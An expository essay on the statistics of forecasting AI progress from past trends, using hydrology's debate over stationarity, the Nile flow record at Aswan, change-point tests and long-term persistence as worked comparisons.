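# Forecasting AI progress from historical trends when the underlying process may be changing: a comparison with hydrology

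## What a forecast from past data assumes

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past data and extending it beyond the last observation. Water engineers have long done something similar when they size dams and levees, using records of past river flow as a guide to future flow. Since 2008 hydrologists, who study water on and under the land, have argued over whether that practice remains valid as the climate changes. Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) rely on the same kind of reasoning, usually with much shorter records, and they raise the same practical question of when a forecaster can extend a past trend.

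Forecasts usually assume that the environment will keep changing in the same way, not that it will stay the same, as the textbook chapter *What can be forecast?* points out. A city whose water use rises by 2% every year is easy to plan for, but planning becomes harder if the growth rate changes to 4% or zero.

Forecasters can extrapolate from three kinds of AI data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the leading models, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. Capability measures include the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which an AI agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. It doubled about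 every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Incident counts are totals of reported harms involving AI, so they can rise because of more harm or more reporting.

Sarma and colleagues warn that extrapolation "assumes continuity" and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They are right, and statisticians have a fairly exact account of what must be continuous.

### The record and the process

A river gauge produces one list of annual flood peaks. If the last century were repeated with the same climate but different weather, the gauge would produce a different list. The list that exists is the *record*. The *process* is a mathematical model of all the lists that could have existed, and it assigns a probability to each range of outcomes. A forecaster has to guess the process from the record alone.

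Stationarity is a property of the process. In words, a process is stationary if its statistical behaviour is the same whenever you look: the same average, the same spread, the same odds of an extreme, the same relation between one year and the next. The formal version goes back to the Russian mathematicians Khinchin and Kolmogorov in the 1930s. Take any set of times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift τ. The process is stationary if the values at t₁, …, tₙ always have the same joint probability distribution as the values at t₁+τ, …, tₙ+τ. Nonstationarity is the absence of that property. (Some hydrologists use the word only where the change follows a known function of time, a quarrel that gets its own section below.)

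A stationary process can produce a record full of apparent change. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari illustrate this in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* with an artificial series of 1,000 points, treating the first 150 as the past. Those 150 points show a large step up at time 70 and a smaller step down at time 120, so standard practice would be to split them into three periods with different statistics. But the process that generated the series was stationary throughout, and the steps were slow fluctuations of a kind that hydrologists call long-term persistence. The average over part of a record varies randomly around the fixed average of the process, so even 150 points can give a poor estimate of it.

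### Growth on a log scale

Any series that grows exponentially is nonstationary in its level. For example, training compute in 2024 did not come from the same distribution as training compute in 2012. If forecasting required a stationary level, every AI extrapolation would fail, so this requirement is too strict to be a useful test.

Taking logarithms is useful when a quantity grows exponentially. If x = x₀eᵍᵗ, then ln x = ln x₀ + gt, a straight line whose slope g is the growth rate. *Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) applies this to the S&P 500 share index from 1950 to 2009. The raw index curves upward with ever larger jumps, while its logarithm rises along a rough line. Except during panics, the monthly changes in the logarithm look much alike over the six decades. The growth rate is therefore plausibly close to stationary, even though the level is not. For AI, then, the question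 is whether the growth rate is stable.

People quote growth rates as either a doubling time or a yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year. If it grows by a factor of F each year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln F months.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Yearly increase | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law for transistors) | 1.41 | 41% | 5.7 |
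| 7 months | 3.28 | 228% | 380 |
| 6 months | 4.00 | 300% | 1,024 |
| 5 months | 5.28 | 428% | 4,096 |

The fourfold-to-sixfold range for training compute corresponds to doubling times of 6 to 4.6 months. Small revisions to the doubling time matter, as the last column shows. After five years, projected compute is four times as high with a five-month doubling time as with a six-month one.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the seven-month doubling into growth of over 200% a year and concludes that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to the length of the tasks. Whether a system that handles three-hour tasks is three times as capable as one that handles one-hour tasks depends on what "capable" means.

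### Separating the trend from the noise

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, give a compact way to write a changing series:

Z = a + bz

Here a and b are known functions of time and z is stationary random noise. Suppose Z is a river's yearly flood peak. If a city upstream paves over its fields, floods get bigger on average, and a rises. If wet years get wetter and dry years get drier around the same average, a stays the same and b rises. Z is nonstationary in both cases, but z is still stationary, so the ordinary statistical tools work on z.

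For a typical AI extrapolation, Z is the logarithm of compute or of time horizon, a is a straight line with slope g, and b is constant. Even if the noise is well-behaved, the forecast depends on assumed values of a and b for years with no data.

A hydrologist can sometimes get a trend's parameters from outside the record, for instance from plans for a dam. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari require a deductive argument for any function of time used in a model, and a check against data that weren't used to build it. AI forecasts mostly get the slope, *a*, by fitting a line to the same points that the forecast then extends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, finds that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year and extends that line to October 2028, while noting that the method leaves out whatever drives the trend. Growth in compute could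 slow down, or AI systems could speed up AI research. Either would change *a*, but the fitted line can't be used to predict when.

### Two models of the same past

Even if the growth rate is stable, a forecaster still has to choose what to assume about the noise, and that choice has a large effect on how confident they should be in the forecast.

One option is a fixed trend line. Each observation equals the line plus an independent error, so a good year leaves no trace in the next. The other is a random walk with drift, in which each observation equals the *previous observation* plus an average step plus an error. A good year then raises every later year too. In symbols, with y as the logarithm of the quantity:

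Fixed trend: yₜ = c + gt + uₜ

Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + g + eₜ

A fixed trend assumes that deviations from the line are stationary, while a random walk assumes that the yearly steps are stationary and allows the series to move arbitrarily far from any line.

Here is an invented series, with years 0 to 8 in units of doublings since the start:

0, 1.2, 1.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 5.8, 7.2, 8.0

The best-fitting line has a slope of exactly one doubling a year and passes through the last point. The average yearly step is also exactly one doubling. So both models give the same account of past growth and the same central forecast. Their 95% prediction intervals, which allow for uncertainty about the growth rate, are another matter:

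| Years ahead | Central forecast | Fixed trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.6 to 9.4 | 8.3 to 9.7 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.5 to 12.5 | 10.5 to 13.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.3 to 16.7 | 13.5 to 18.5 |

Eight years out, the fixed trend puts the quantity within a factor of 1.6 of the central forecast, and the random walk puts it within a factor of 5.6. Because the series doubles once a year, those factors correspond to errors of about eight months and two and a half years in the date of a milestone.

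The reason is in the error formula. For a random walk with yearly variance s² and m past steps, the forecast variance h years ahead is

s² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the forecast. The h²/m term comes from estimating the growth rate from only m steps, because the forecast repeats any error in that estimate every year. A fixed trend line also has an h² term for the same reason, but shocks do not accumulate around it.

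The two models also respond differently to new data. Suppose the total reaches 10 doublings in year 9, one more than forecast. Refitting the line raises the forecast for year 16 from 16 to about 16.7. The random walk continues from the new point with a slightly higher average step, which raises its forecast to about 17.8.

Nine points cannot settle whether a series follows a trend line or a random walk, and choosing the wrong model can make the estimated error much too small or too large. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated series of 100 points from each model and fitted the other. When they fitted a line to a random walk, the standard formula gave an error in the growth rate of 0.04 percentage points, while the actual error was about 0.51, twelve times larger. Fitting a random walk to a series that followed a line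 overstated the error about tenfold. So the band around an AI trend line may be narrow only because the forecaster chose to fit a line.

Decent evidence favors the random walk with drift over the trend line for technology in general. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested both on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, making more than 6,000 forecasts. Each forecast started at a past date, used only the previous few years of data, and extended up to 20 years ahead. The random walk with drift was more accurate on average, especially at short range, and its errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. However, its mean squared error was about twice what the simple version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Longer histories gave better forecasts, as they should if growth rates are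 stable.

That is about the best general case for extrapolation, but it covers unit costs, mostly of chemicals, hardware and energy, and not what AI systems can do. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over their full records. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop, so the test probably makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it was.

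### When the trend itself changes

Both models above keep g constant. If g has changed, the first task is to identify the kind of change, and the invented series can serve as an example for that too.

A *level shift* is a one-off jump after which the series grows at its old rate. For example, the series jumps to 10 doublings in year 9, then goes back to growing by one doubling a year. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the growth rate. In that case, the series also reaches 10 doublings in year 9, but because growth is now two doublings a year. The two are identical in year 9 and differ by one doubling in year 10, which a noisy series can hide. The decision to revise a forecast matters most at this early stage, when the data are least able to distinguish the two. By year 16, the level shift has led to 17 doublings and the slope change to 24, a gap of a factor of 128.

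A forecaster who has to decide anyway can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm*, or type I error, is finding a change that didn't happen. An analyst who split those 150 stationary points into three regimes would be making this error. A *missed change*, or type II error, is failing to find a change that did happen. A forecaster who attributed years 9 and 10 to luck and kept forecasting one doubling a year would be making this one. For a given amount of data, a stricter test produces fewer false alarms but more missed changes.

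Ordinary significance tests are designed mainly to limit false alarms, which is not always the right priority. Milly and colleagues argue that where physics gives a strong reason to expect a trend, planners should worry about missing it even while noise still hides it. This argument applies to AI only to the extent that there is a comparably strong reason, independent of the data, to expect growth to speed up or slow down. Possible reasons include limits on spending and AI systems that do AI research, but none is as well established as thermodynamics.

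The best way to avoid fooling oneself is an *out-of-sample test*, which checks a model against data not used to fit it. For example, a line fitted to years 0 to 5 can be tested on how well it predicts years 6 to 8. A close fit to the data used for fitting is much weaker evidence that a model predicts well. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits several curves to AI capability data and finds that an S-shaped one has the smallest error on the points used to fit it. That curve soon flattens, whereas an exponential fitted to similar data rises ever faster. But the comparison uses few models and no held-out data, and the paper acknowledges that its model builds in a plateau unless there is a new breakthrough.

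*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests its method by forecasting from only the data available in September 2024. That forecast would have been slightly too low. The error could be an early sign of a change in slope, a one-time jump from a good batch of models, or noise, and a single forecast date isn't enough to determine which.

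## The Nile at Aswan: telling a lasting change from a long fluctuation

The yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan, in southern Egypt, is a standard data set for deciding whether a series has really changed. It covers 1871 to 1970 and comes from a 1978 paper by the statistician George Cobb, according to *Flow of the River Nile*, a manual page in R Documentation for the statistics program R. *Break point model tests*, a university course file, gives an average flow of 109.8 billion cubic metres a year up to 1898 and 85.0 billion from 1899 on, a drop of 23%. Yearly flows in the two periods still overlap, with only 81 billion in 1877 and 112 billion in 1916.

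Analysts mostly agree about the date of the drop, but its cause is much less clear. Cobb and Betken (2016, *Change point estimation based on Wilcoxon tests*) put it at 1898, while others chose 1899. Part of that difference is convention, because some methods report the last year at the old level and others the first year at the new one. *Detection of trend changes in time series using Bayesian inference* (2011) gives a range of 1895 to 1901, with over 95% confidence.

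### What could have caused the drop

The first Aswan dam probably did not cause the drop in flow, although this is the popular explanation and the course file states it as fact. The dam was built between 1898 and 1902, which matches the timing of the drop, but flow was already low in 1899 and 1900, years before the dam was finished. A reservoir also mostly moves water from one season to another, so it has little effect on the yearly total. The original reservoir held about one billion cubic metres, whereas yearly flow was 25 billion cubic metres lower after the drop.

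A better version of the dam story is that the measurements changed. A new dam gives engineers a new way to measure discharge, which can shift every later value without any change in the river. Macneill, Tang and Jandhyala (1991), in *A search for the source of the Nile's change-points*, speculate that measurement and water politics explain the drop. They also found that the flows before 1907 look like independent noise, while later flows are strongly correlated from year to year. A drier climate could lower the average without introducing this correlation, so the finding is some evidence for a change in method.

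Cobb attributed the change to climate and, as Betken reports, cited rainfall records that suggest tropical rainfall declined at about the same time. This is the most useful evidence of the three because it comes from outside the flow record.

The drop could also have been a long fluctuation in the weather, produced by a stationary process. Macneill and colleagues mention a model of this kind as a competing hypothesis.

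The explanations lead to different forecasts. If the climate moved to a drier state, 85 billion is a good guess for the next few decades. If only the measurements changed, future readings will also be near 85 billion, but the old readings need correcting and farmers have as much water as before. If the drop was part of a long fluctuation, the flow should eventually rise again, though nobody could say when.

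### Pettitt's rank test

Hydrologists often use A. N. Pettitt's 1979 test to look for a single abrupt change. It compares values only by rank, so one freak flood cannot dominate the result.

Pick a candidate date, and compare every year before it with every year after it. Score +1 if the earlier year is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 for a tie. The total is U. Do this for every possible date, and let K be the largest U, ignoring its sign. The date that produces K is the estimated change-point. In symbols, for a split after year τ:

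U_τ = Σ_{i≤τ} Σ_{j>τ} sgn(xᵢ − xⱼ),  K = max |U_τ|

For example, take the five values 9, 8, 3, 4, 2. A split after the second value gives six comparisons, and the earlier value is higher in all of them, so U = 6. Every other split gives 4, so K = 6. Shuffling five different numbers at random gives a K of 6 one time in three, even though the drop here looks clear.

For longer series, the probability of a K at least this large when nothing has changed is approximately

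p ≈ 2 exp(−6K² / (n³ + n²))

Splitting the Aswan record after 1898 gives 28 × 72 = 2,016 comparisons between an earlier and a later year. The earlier year has the higher flow in 1,814 of them and the lower flow in 197, with five ties. U is therefore 1,814 − 197 = 1,617, the largest value for any date, and p is about 4 in 10 million.

That p-value depends on strong assumptions. *Comparative analysis of nonparametric change-point detectors commonly used in hydrology* (Zhou, van Nooijen and colleagues, 2019) describes the test for independent values with at most one change. Independence is the doubtful assumption for rivers, and I give numbers on it below.

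Jassby and Cloern warn users of their software, in *pett {wql}*, that the test also produces a change-point when the real change is smooth. Twenty values that rise by the same amount every year give K = 100, a change-point in the middle and a p-value of 0.002. Since AI capabilities and training compute keep growing, an analyst would have to remove the trend first or apply the test to yearly growth rates.

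### Segmented regression, and the price of searching

Segmented regression allows for more than one change. It splits the record into pieces and fits a separate average or sloping line to each. For each number of breaks, the software selects the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors.

More breaks generally fit better, even in pure noise, so the analyst needs a penalty for extra parameters. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where lower is better:

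BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n + constant

RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. Each extra break adds two parameters, a new average and a date. With 100 years of data, it therefore has to lower the first term by more than 2 ln 100 = 9.2 to be worth including. *Break point model tests* has the results for Aswan:

| Breaks | Last year before each break | Sum of squared errors (millions) | BIC |
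|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.84 | 1318 |
| 1 | 1898 | 1.60 | 1270 |
| 2 | 1898, 1953 | 1.55 | 1276 |
| 3 | 1898, 1938, 1953 | 1.54 | 1285 |

The first break lowers the first term by 57, far more than the penalty it adds. The second lowers it by only 3, less than the penalty, so BIC is lowest with one break. Macneill and colleagues counted two more changes, at 1954 and 1965, so the choice of method matters for the smaller changes but not for the large one.

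Searching for the date also makes ordinary significance tests misleading. Suppose an analyst has 100 independent values, with no real change in them, and decides in advance to compare the first half with the second. U then has a 5% chance of exceeding about 569 in absolute value. If the analyst instead tries every date and picks the one where U is largest in absolute value, the chance of exceeding 569 rises to about 29%, so a test that treats this date as fixed in advance will give a false alarm far more often than 5% of the time.

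Pettitt's formula already accounts for the search for a change date, because it applies to the largest U across all dates rather than the U at one chosen date. For Aswan, a test that treats 1898 as fixed in advance gives a p-value of about 5 in 10 billion, compared with 4 in 10 million from Pettitt's formula. Ignoring the search makes the p-value several hundred times too small, but the drop in flow is so large that it is statistically significant either way.

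Most changes are harder to detect than this one, and recent changes are the hardest. Zhou and colleagues ran three tests on thousands of artificial series and found that all three often missed changes near either end and gave biased dates for them. At Aswan, the flow in 1899 was lower than in any of the previous 28 years. If an engineer at the time had known Pettitt's formula and applied it after every year's flow, the p-value would still have been 0.12 after 1903, with five years in a row below the old average. It would have been 0.06 after 1904 and 0.03 after 1905. Detecting a 23% drop at the usual 5% threshold would therefore have taken seven years, and testing every year also raises the chance of a false alarm. Anyone checking whether an AI capability index has recently sped up has the same problem, because the suspected break is always near the end of the data.

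### How much a hundred correlated years are worth

All of these p-values are calculated as if the years were independent. If a wet year tends to follow a wet year, each new year adds less information than an independent year would.

The simplest model of such dependence, a first-order autoregression, makes each year's deviation from the average equal to r times the previous year's deviation plus fresh noise. The correlation between neighbouring years is then r, between years two apart it is r², and so on. For estimating an average, n values from this model are worth roughly

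n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent values. This is the *effective sample size*. With r = 0.9, a hundred years are worth about five.

It's less obvious which r to use for the Nile. *Online estimation methods for irregular autoregressive models* (2023) reports 0.258, after removing a smooth trend from the series. Other treatments of the same hundred numbers give different answers:

| What the analyst removes first | r | Effective sample size |
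|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 33 |
| A smooth trend | 0.26 | 59 |
| One step after 1898 | 0.16 | 72 |

This is a bit circular. An analyst who counts the drop as noise gets a high r, and then has less evidence that the drop is real. An analyst who counts it as a real change gets a low r and more evidence. At Aswan it doesn't matter much. The drop is 8.7 standard errors if the years are independent, and still about 5 with the highest r in the table. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.)

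Weaker results are more likely to lose their significance when the test accounts for correlation. *Trend Detection*, a set of lecture notes, simulates 100 values from this model with r = 0.5 and no trend. The ordinary test gives a significant trend, with a p-value of 0.034. The p-value rises to about 0.1 when the test first estimates the correlation and then compares the result with artificial series that have the same correlation.

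### Hurst and long-term persistence

The autoregressive model has a short memory. Even with r = 0.5, the correlation between values ten years apart is only 0.001. Harold Edwin Hurst, a hydrologist who spent a long career in Egypt studying the Nile, found that many natural records have a longer memory than this.

Hurst wanted to know how much storage a reservoir needs to release the same amount of water every year, filling in wet years and emptying in dry ones. To calculate this, an engineer subtracts the average flow from each year's flow and keeps a running total of the differences. The highest point of that total minus the lowest is the *adjusted range*, which is the storage needed. Dividing it by the standard deviation allows comparison between different rivers, or between rivers and tree rings.

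If years are independent of one another, the rescaled range grows roughly as the square root of the record's length, so a record four times as long needs twice the storage. In 1951 Hurst published an analysis of 690 series covering 75 phenomena, including river levels, rainfall, mud layers and sunspots. The range typically grew as the record's length to the power 0.72, so a record four times as long needs about 2.7 times the storage. This exponent is now called the Hurst coefficient, H. A value of 0.5 corresponds to independence or short memory, and values between 0.5 and 1 correspond to long-term persistence.

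The number 0.72 is not very reliable. *A brief history of long memory* (2014) points out that Hurst used an inappropriate method, different from the modern one, and that most people who cite the number don't know this. But better methods find even more persistence in the Nile. Statisticians often use d = H − 0.5, and a process is stationary only if d is below 0.5. Estimates of d for a 663-year record of the Nile's yearly minimum levels are about 0.4, so H is about 0.9. *Bayesian Consistency for Long Memory Processes* (2024) concludes that this series is stationary.

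In a process with d = 0.4, the correlation is 0.67 between neighbouring years, 0.42 between years ten apart, and 0.27 between years a century apart. In an autoregression with the same correlation between neighbouring years, the correlation between years ten apart is only 0.02.

A stationary process can produce apparent trends, and steps like those in Koutsoyiannis and Montanari's artificial series, when it combines fluctuations lasting from a few years to many centuries. A 100-year record is too short for the slowest fluctuations to reverse, so part of one looks like a trend. A fairly quick passage from a high phase to a low phase looks like a step. Slater, Anderson and colleagues warn in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* that a shift lasting 30 years may be a temporary excursion within a 100-year record.

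Persistence this strong also makes the effective sample size tiny. In the standard model, n years of data are equivalent to n^(2−2H) independent years. With H = 0.9, a hundred years are equivalent to about 2.5 independent years, and a thousand years to about four.

### Was the drop at Aswan a long swing?

If the flows at Aswan had H = 0.9, the drop would be a little over two standard errors instead of 8.7, even before allowing for the search over dates. A long fluctuation is therefore a plausible explanation for the drop.

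Statistical tests have difficulty telling a lasting change in the average from the long fluctuations of a series with long memory. Berkes, Horváth and colleagues (2006), in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, note that most tests for long memory also give a positive result when the average has shifted, and that many tests for a shift give one when there is long memory. A positive result therefore shows only that the series isn't independent noise around a constant average.

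The method splits the series at the most likely date of a shift and tests each part again. If one shift explains the whole pattern, each part should look like ordinary short-memory noise, whereas a persistent process should still wander more than such noise within each part.

At Aswan, this kind of check mostly favours a shift. Removing one step reduces the correlation between neighbouring years from 0.50 to 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 values. *Identification of Breakpoints in Time Series* (2025), a teaching page that uses the same data, recommends this diagnostic. The reduction isn't decisive, because removing the best-fitting step would also lower the correlation in a persistent series. Betken and Wendler (2015) provide better evidence in *Subsampling for General Statistics under Long Range Dependence*. Their test allows for long memory and compares the difference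 between the periods before and after a possible shift with the fluctuations within each period. It rejects a constant average at the 5% level for any H between 0.5 and 1. However, a single step doesn't explain the strong correlation that Macneill and colleagues found after 1907.

A lasting shift in the recorded level therefore seems more likely than a long fluctuation. A change in rainfall and a change in the measurements would both produce the same step, so we need outside evidence, such as Cobb's rainfall records, to tell them apart.

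### Cohn and Lins: the same slope, a very different p-value

The same difficulty arises with gradual trends, where it has caused more controversy. Timothy Cohn and Harry Lins of the US Geological Survey studied it in *Nature’s style* (2005), three years before other hydrologists declared stationarity dead. They generated thousands of artificial series with known persistence and no trend, then counted how often standard tests found a trend anyway. The series had 100 to 2,000 values, with d from 0 to 0.4. Each test was supposed to give a false alarm 5% of the time.

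The ordinary test fits a straight line and assumes independent noise. With d around 0.35, which is realistic for rivers, it gave a false alarm about half the time. A test that allows for autoregressive noise did better, but at d = 0.4 its false alarm rate was still five times too high. A third test, which allows for long-term persistence, had a rate close to 15% in some cases. Only an adjusted version of the third test came close to the intended 5%.

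Longer records barely helped to tell a lasting change from a long fluctuation. In a persistent process, a longer record also includes longer fluctuations, and some are always slow enough to look like a trend. This is surprising if you are used to independent data, where more observations solve most problems.

A stricter test usually misses more true trends, but when the noise was independent, the adjusted test was only slightly worse at finding them than the ordinary one. That is a good argument for using the adjusted test by default.

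Cohn and Lins then applied the tests to yearly temperatures in the northern hemisphere from 1856 to 2002:

| Assumed noise | Estimated trend (°C per year) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0045 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Autoregressive | 0.0047 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Long-term persistence | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Long-term persistence, adjusted test | 0.0050 | 0.009 |
| Long-term persistence plus autoregressive | 0.0045 | 0.07 |

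The estimated slope is nearly the same in every row, but the p-value varies by 25 orders of magnitude. We can't tell from the data which row is right, because 147 years is too short to measure centuries-long fluctuations accurately. A tiny p-value may therefore mostly reflect an assumption about the noise. However, the trend remains significant at the 1% level when the model includes persistence alone, and loses significance only when the model includes both kinds of memory.

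Other statisticians disagreed in the same way about a similar record, monthly Northern Hemisphere temperatures from 1854 to 1989. As Betken recounts, one analysis found a linear trend, two that allowed for more general noise found no good evidence of one, and two tests that allow for long memory still rejected stationarity. The estimated change-points are in 1924.

Cohn and Lins accepted that the planet had warmed. They asked whether natural dynamics could be the cause, and answered that "it seems the answer might be yes". This is defensible as a claim about what one temperature series can prove, but it leaves out most of what people know about the climate.

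The case that humans are warming the planet rests on physics and the pattern of change, not on a trend test. Physicists can measure carbon dioxide absorbing infrared radiation in a laboratory, and scientists predicted in the nineteenth century that it would cause warming, before most of the warming happened. A natural fluctuation that only moved heat from the oceans to the air would leave the oceans cooler, but they have warmed. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. The trend test uses only a list of 147 yearly temperatures, so none of this evidence affects its p-value.

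The years since 2002 also provide an out-of-sample test. If the warming until 2002 had been a long swing around a fixed average, the best forecast would have been a slow return toward that average. Instead, the northern hemisphere has kept warming, at a higher rate than any slope in the table.

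## The dispute over whether stationarity is dead

Cohn and Lins had asked what a single temperature record could prove. In *Stationarity is Dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues asked the more practical question of what engineers should assume when they build a dam. In the two-page article, published in *Science* in 2008, they told water planners to stop assuming stationarity by default. The world was then spending more than $500 billion a year on water infrastructure, and much of that infrastructure would stay in use for decades.

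### What water planning had assumed

An engineer designing a spillway needs to know how likely a very large flood is. The standard approach treats that probability as fixed and estimates it from the river's record. The estimate may be poor, but it should improve with more data, such as another decade of measurements, records from nearby rivers or traces of ancient floods.

Few water professionals took the assumption literally. Dams, drainage and paving change a river, and planners have methods for correcting old records for these changes. Planners also knew that the climate varies naturally, but they considered the variations small enough to ignore. Jerry Webb of the US Army Corps of Engineers said at a 2010 workshop in Boulder, Colorado, that no applied hydrologist had ever believed in true stationarity (*Workshop on Nonstationarity, Hydrologic Frequency Analysis, and Water Management*,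 Olsen, Kiang and Waskom, 2010).

Human-caused warming is harder to correct for because it affects rivers everywhere and keeps growing. Warmer air carries more water vapour, so more rain falls where winds bring moist air together. The dry zones at the edge of the tropics appear to be spreading toward the poles. Melting glaciers add water to rivers for a while, but as glaciers and snowpack shrink, rivers lose a natural reservoir that evens out their flow.

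Milly and colleagues acknowledged that planners had had sensible reasons to wait. Rivers had not clearly left their historical range, engineers' allowances for short records also covered a small change in climate, and climate projections weren't credible. By 2008, however, climate models could reproduce the broad global pattern of past streamflow trends, and natural variability was unlikely to have produced that pattern. The models also projected changes large enough to take rivers outside their historical range within the lifetime of a new dam. The evidence was weaker for floods, which have been the subject of much of the later argument. Attempts to detect a worldwide change in flood frequency had given equivocal results.

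The article includes a map of projected changes in runoff by mid-century, coloured wherever at least eight of 12 climate models agree on whether runoff will rise or fall. That is a low bar, because at least eight would agree 39% of the time if each model's result were a coin toss. The map is therefore more useful as evidence that runoff will change in many places than as a forecast for any one river.

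The article proposed replacing stationarity with probabilities that change over time, which planners would estimate by combining river records, evidence of ancient flows and several climate models. It also recommended that agencies keep their gauges in place instead of moving them from river to river, as hydrologists had been doing on the theory that a river's statistics stay the same once measured. The article didn't contain a finished method, and seven years later its authors still didn't think anyone had found one.

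### What counts as nonstationary

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari objected to the vocabulary. In March 2014 they found 1,350 papers on Google Scholar containing the phrase "Stationarity is dead" and one containing "Stationarity is alive". They think most of the 1,350 confuse nonstationarity with change. They call a process nonstationary only if its statistics follow a deterministic function of time, meaning one an analyst can write down and calculate for future dates.

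By this definition, a river whose average varies unpredictably can be stationary. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, explain why with a simple case. As a numerical illustration, suppose yearly flows vary around their average with a standard deviation of 20, and the average is itself random, with a standard deviation of 15. Nobody can say in advance which years will have a high average, so the forecast distribution is the same for every future year. Its standard deviation is √(20² + 15²) = 25, compared with 20 if the average were fixed.

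Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, similarly complained that announcing the death of stationarity suggests that a series with a trend has no stationary random part, or that this part no longer matters much.

In their 2015 reply, Milly and colleagues agreed about the random part, z in their formula Z = a + bz. They had never meant that its stationarity was dead, only that the flow itself, Z, no longer has fixed odds. They doubted that many readers had misunderstood, and they are probably right, since the 2008 article was plainly about quantities such as yearly streamflow.

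They also noticed that their critics had partly conceded the point. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?*, had suggested that planners might allow for extra uncertainty from human influence on the climate. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommended assuming stationarity with "larger uncertainty" where there are no credible predictions. But if the range of likely outcomes is wider for the future than it was for the past, the probabilities have changed over time, which is nonstationarity. The critics could answer that the range was always that wide and that the records were too short to show it. This answer works for slow natural fluctuations but less well for greenhouse gases, because their concentration was much lower when many of the recorded floods occurred.

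### What flood records can show

Lins and Cohn focused more on the evidence than on the definition. They accepted that nonstationarity exists in nature, but thought hydrologists rarely have enough data to detect it, because long-term persistence can look just like a trend. They wrote that when nobody understands how a process behaves in the long run, "humility may be more important than physics", and a simple model with familiar flaws may be better than a sophisticated one of unknown accuracy.

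Their workshop paper, in the volume that Olsen and colleagues edited, has two good examples. Alaska outside the Arctic was warmer in 2001 than in 1951, but the warming came in one jump of about 3°C in 1976 and 1977, and temperatures fell slightly before and after it. A trend line that spans the jump slopes up, while one that ends before it or starts after it slopes down. The other example uses yearly flood peaks from 1948 to 2007 at 1,491 US river gauges in undeveloped watersheds. Floods grew in some regions and shrank in others, with no consistent trend overall.

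Other studies of US floods had similar results. Villarini and colleagues remarked in *On the stationarity of annual flood peaks in the continental United States* (2009) that proclaiming the end of stationarity is easier than proving it from flood peaks. Even Robert Hirsch, who co-wrote the 2008 article, reported very mixed flood trends in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011). In *Untenable nonstationarity* (2018), Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo applied trend tests to 250 undisturbed US rivers and found that the results could change dramatically when they used daily flows to estimate the correlation between years. They concluded that trend tests cannot justify a nonstationary model.

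Milly and colleagues accepted most of this. They wrote that stationarity is very hard to reject from records alone once hydrologists allow for long-term persistence, but that they had never proposed to rely on records alone. A warmer atmosphere has to change the water cycle, so planners have a reason to expect change before they look at any river records. A trend test that detects no change is weak evidence for stationarity, because it would probably detect none even if the river were changing.

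The costs of the two kinds of error also matter. Suppose that failing to prepare for a real change costs four times as much as preparing for one that never comes. Preparing is then worthwhile if the probability of change is above one in five. A planner who waits for significance at the 5% level applies a much stricter standard, usually without having compared the costs.

This reply is strong, but physics provides much better evidence that rivers will change than about how a particular river will change. A town that raises its levees for bigger floods has wasted its money if its floods get smaller.

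### When a function of time is justified

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari do accept nonstationary models, on two conditions:

- The analyst must deduce the function of time from a mechanism, and not from the shape of the data.
- The function must agree with data that the analyst did not use to build the model.

Their artificial series, in which a stationary process produced two steps, shows why they ask for this. A model with three separate averages would fit the first 150 values closely, but it fails the first condition because no mechanism explains the steps. It is also useless for forecasting because it can't predict the date or size of the next step.

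A stationary model with persistence does better. For the near future, the best guess is close to the current local average, with a fairly narrow range, because a persistent series tends to stay near where it is. For the distant future, the best guess is the long-run average, with a wider range. The forecast depends on the time horizon, even though the process never changes.

A river below a growing city can meet both conditions. The analyst knows how much paved land there was each year, understands why paving makes floods bigger, and can check the relationship against years not used to fit the model. A planned dam or water withdrawal also qualifies, because engineers know roughly what it will do and when.

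Koutsoyiannis and Montanari are strict about this because a function of time can make a forecast look more certain than it is. Using one means treating part of the past variation as the effect of a known cause, and less of it as random. If the cause isn't real, the forecast range is too narrow, and planners underestimate the risk of a flood or drought.

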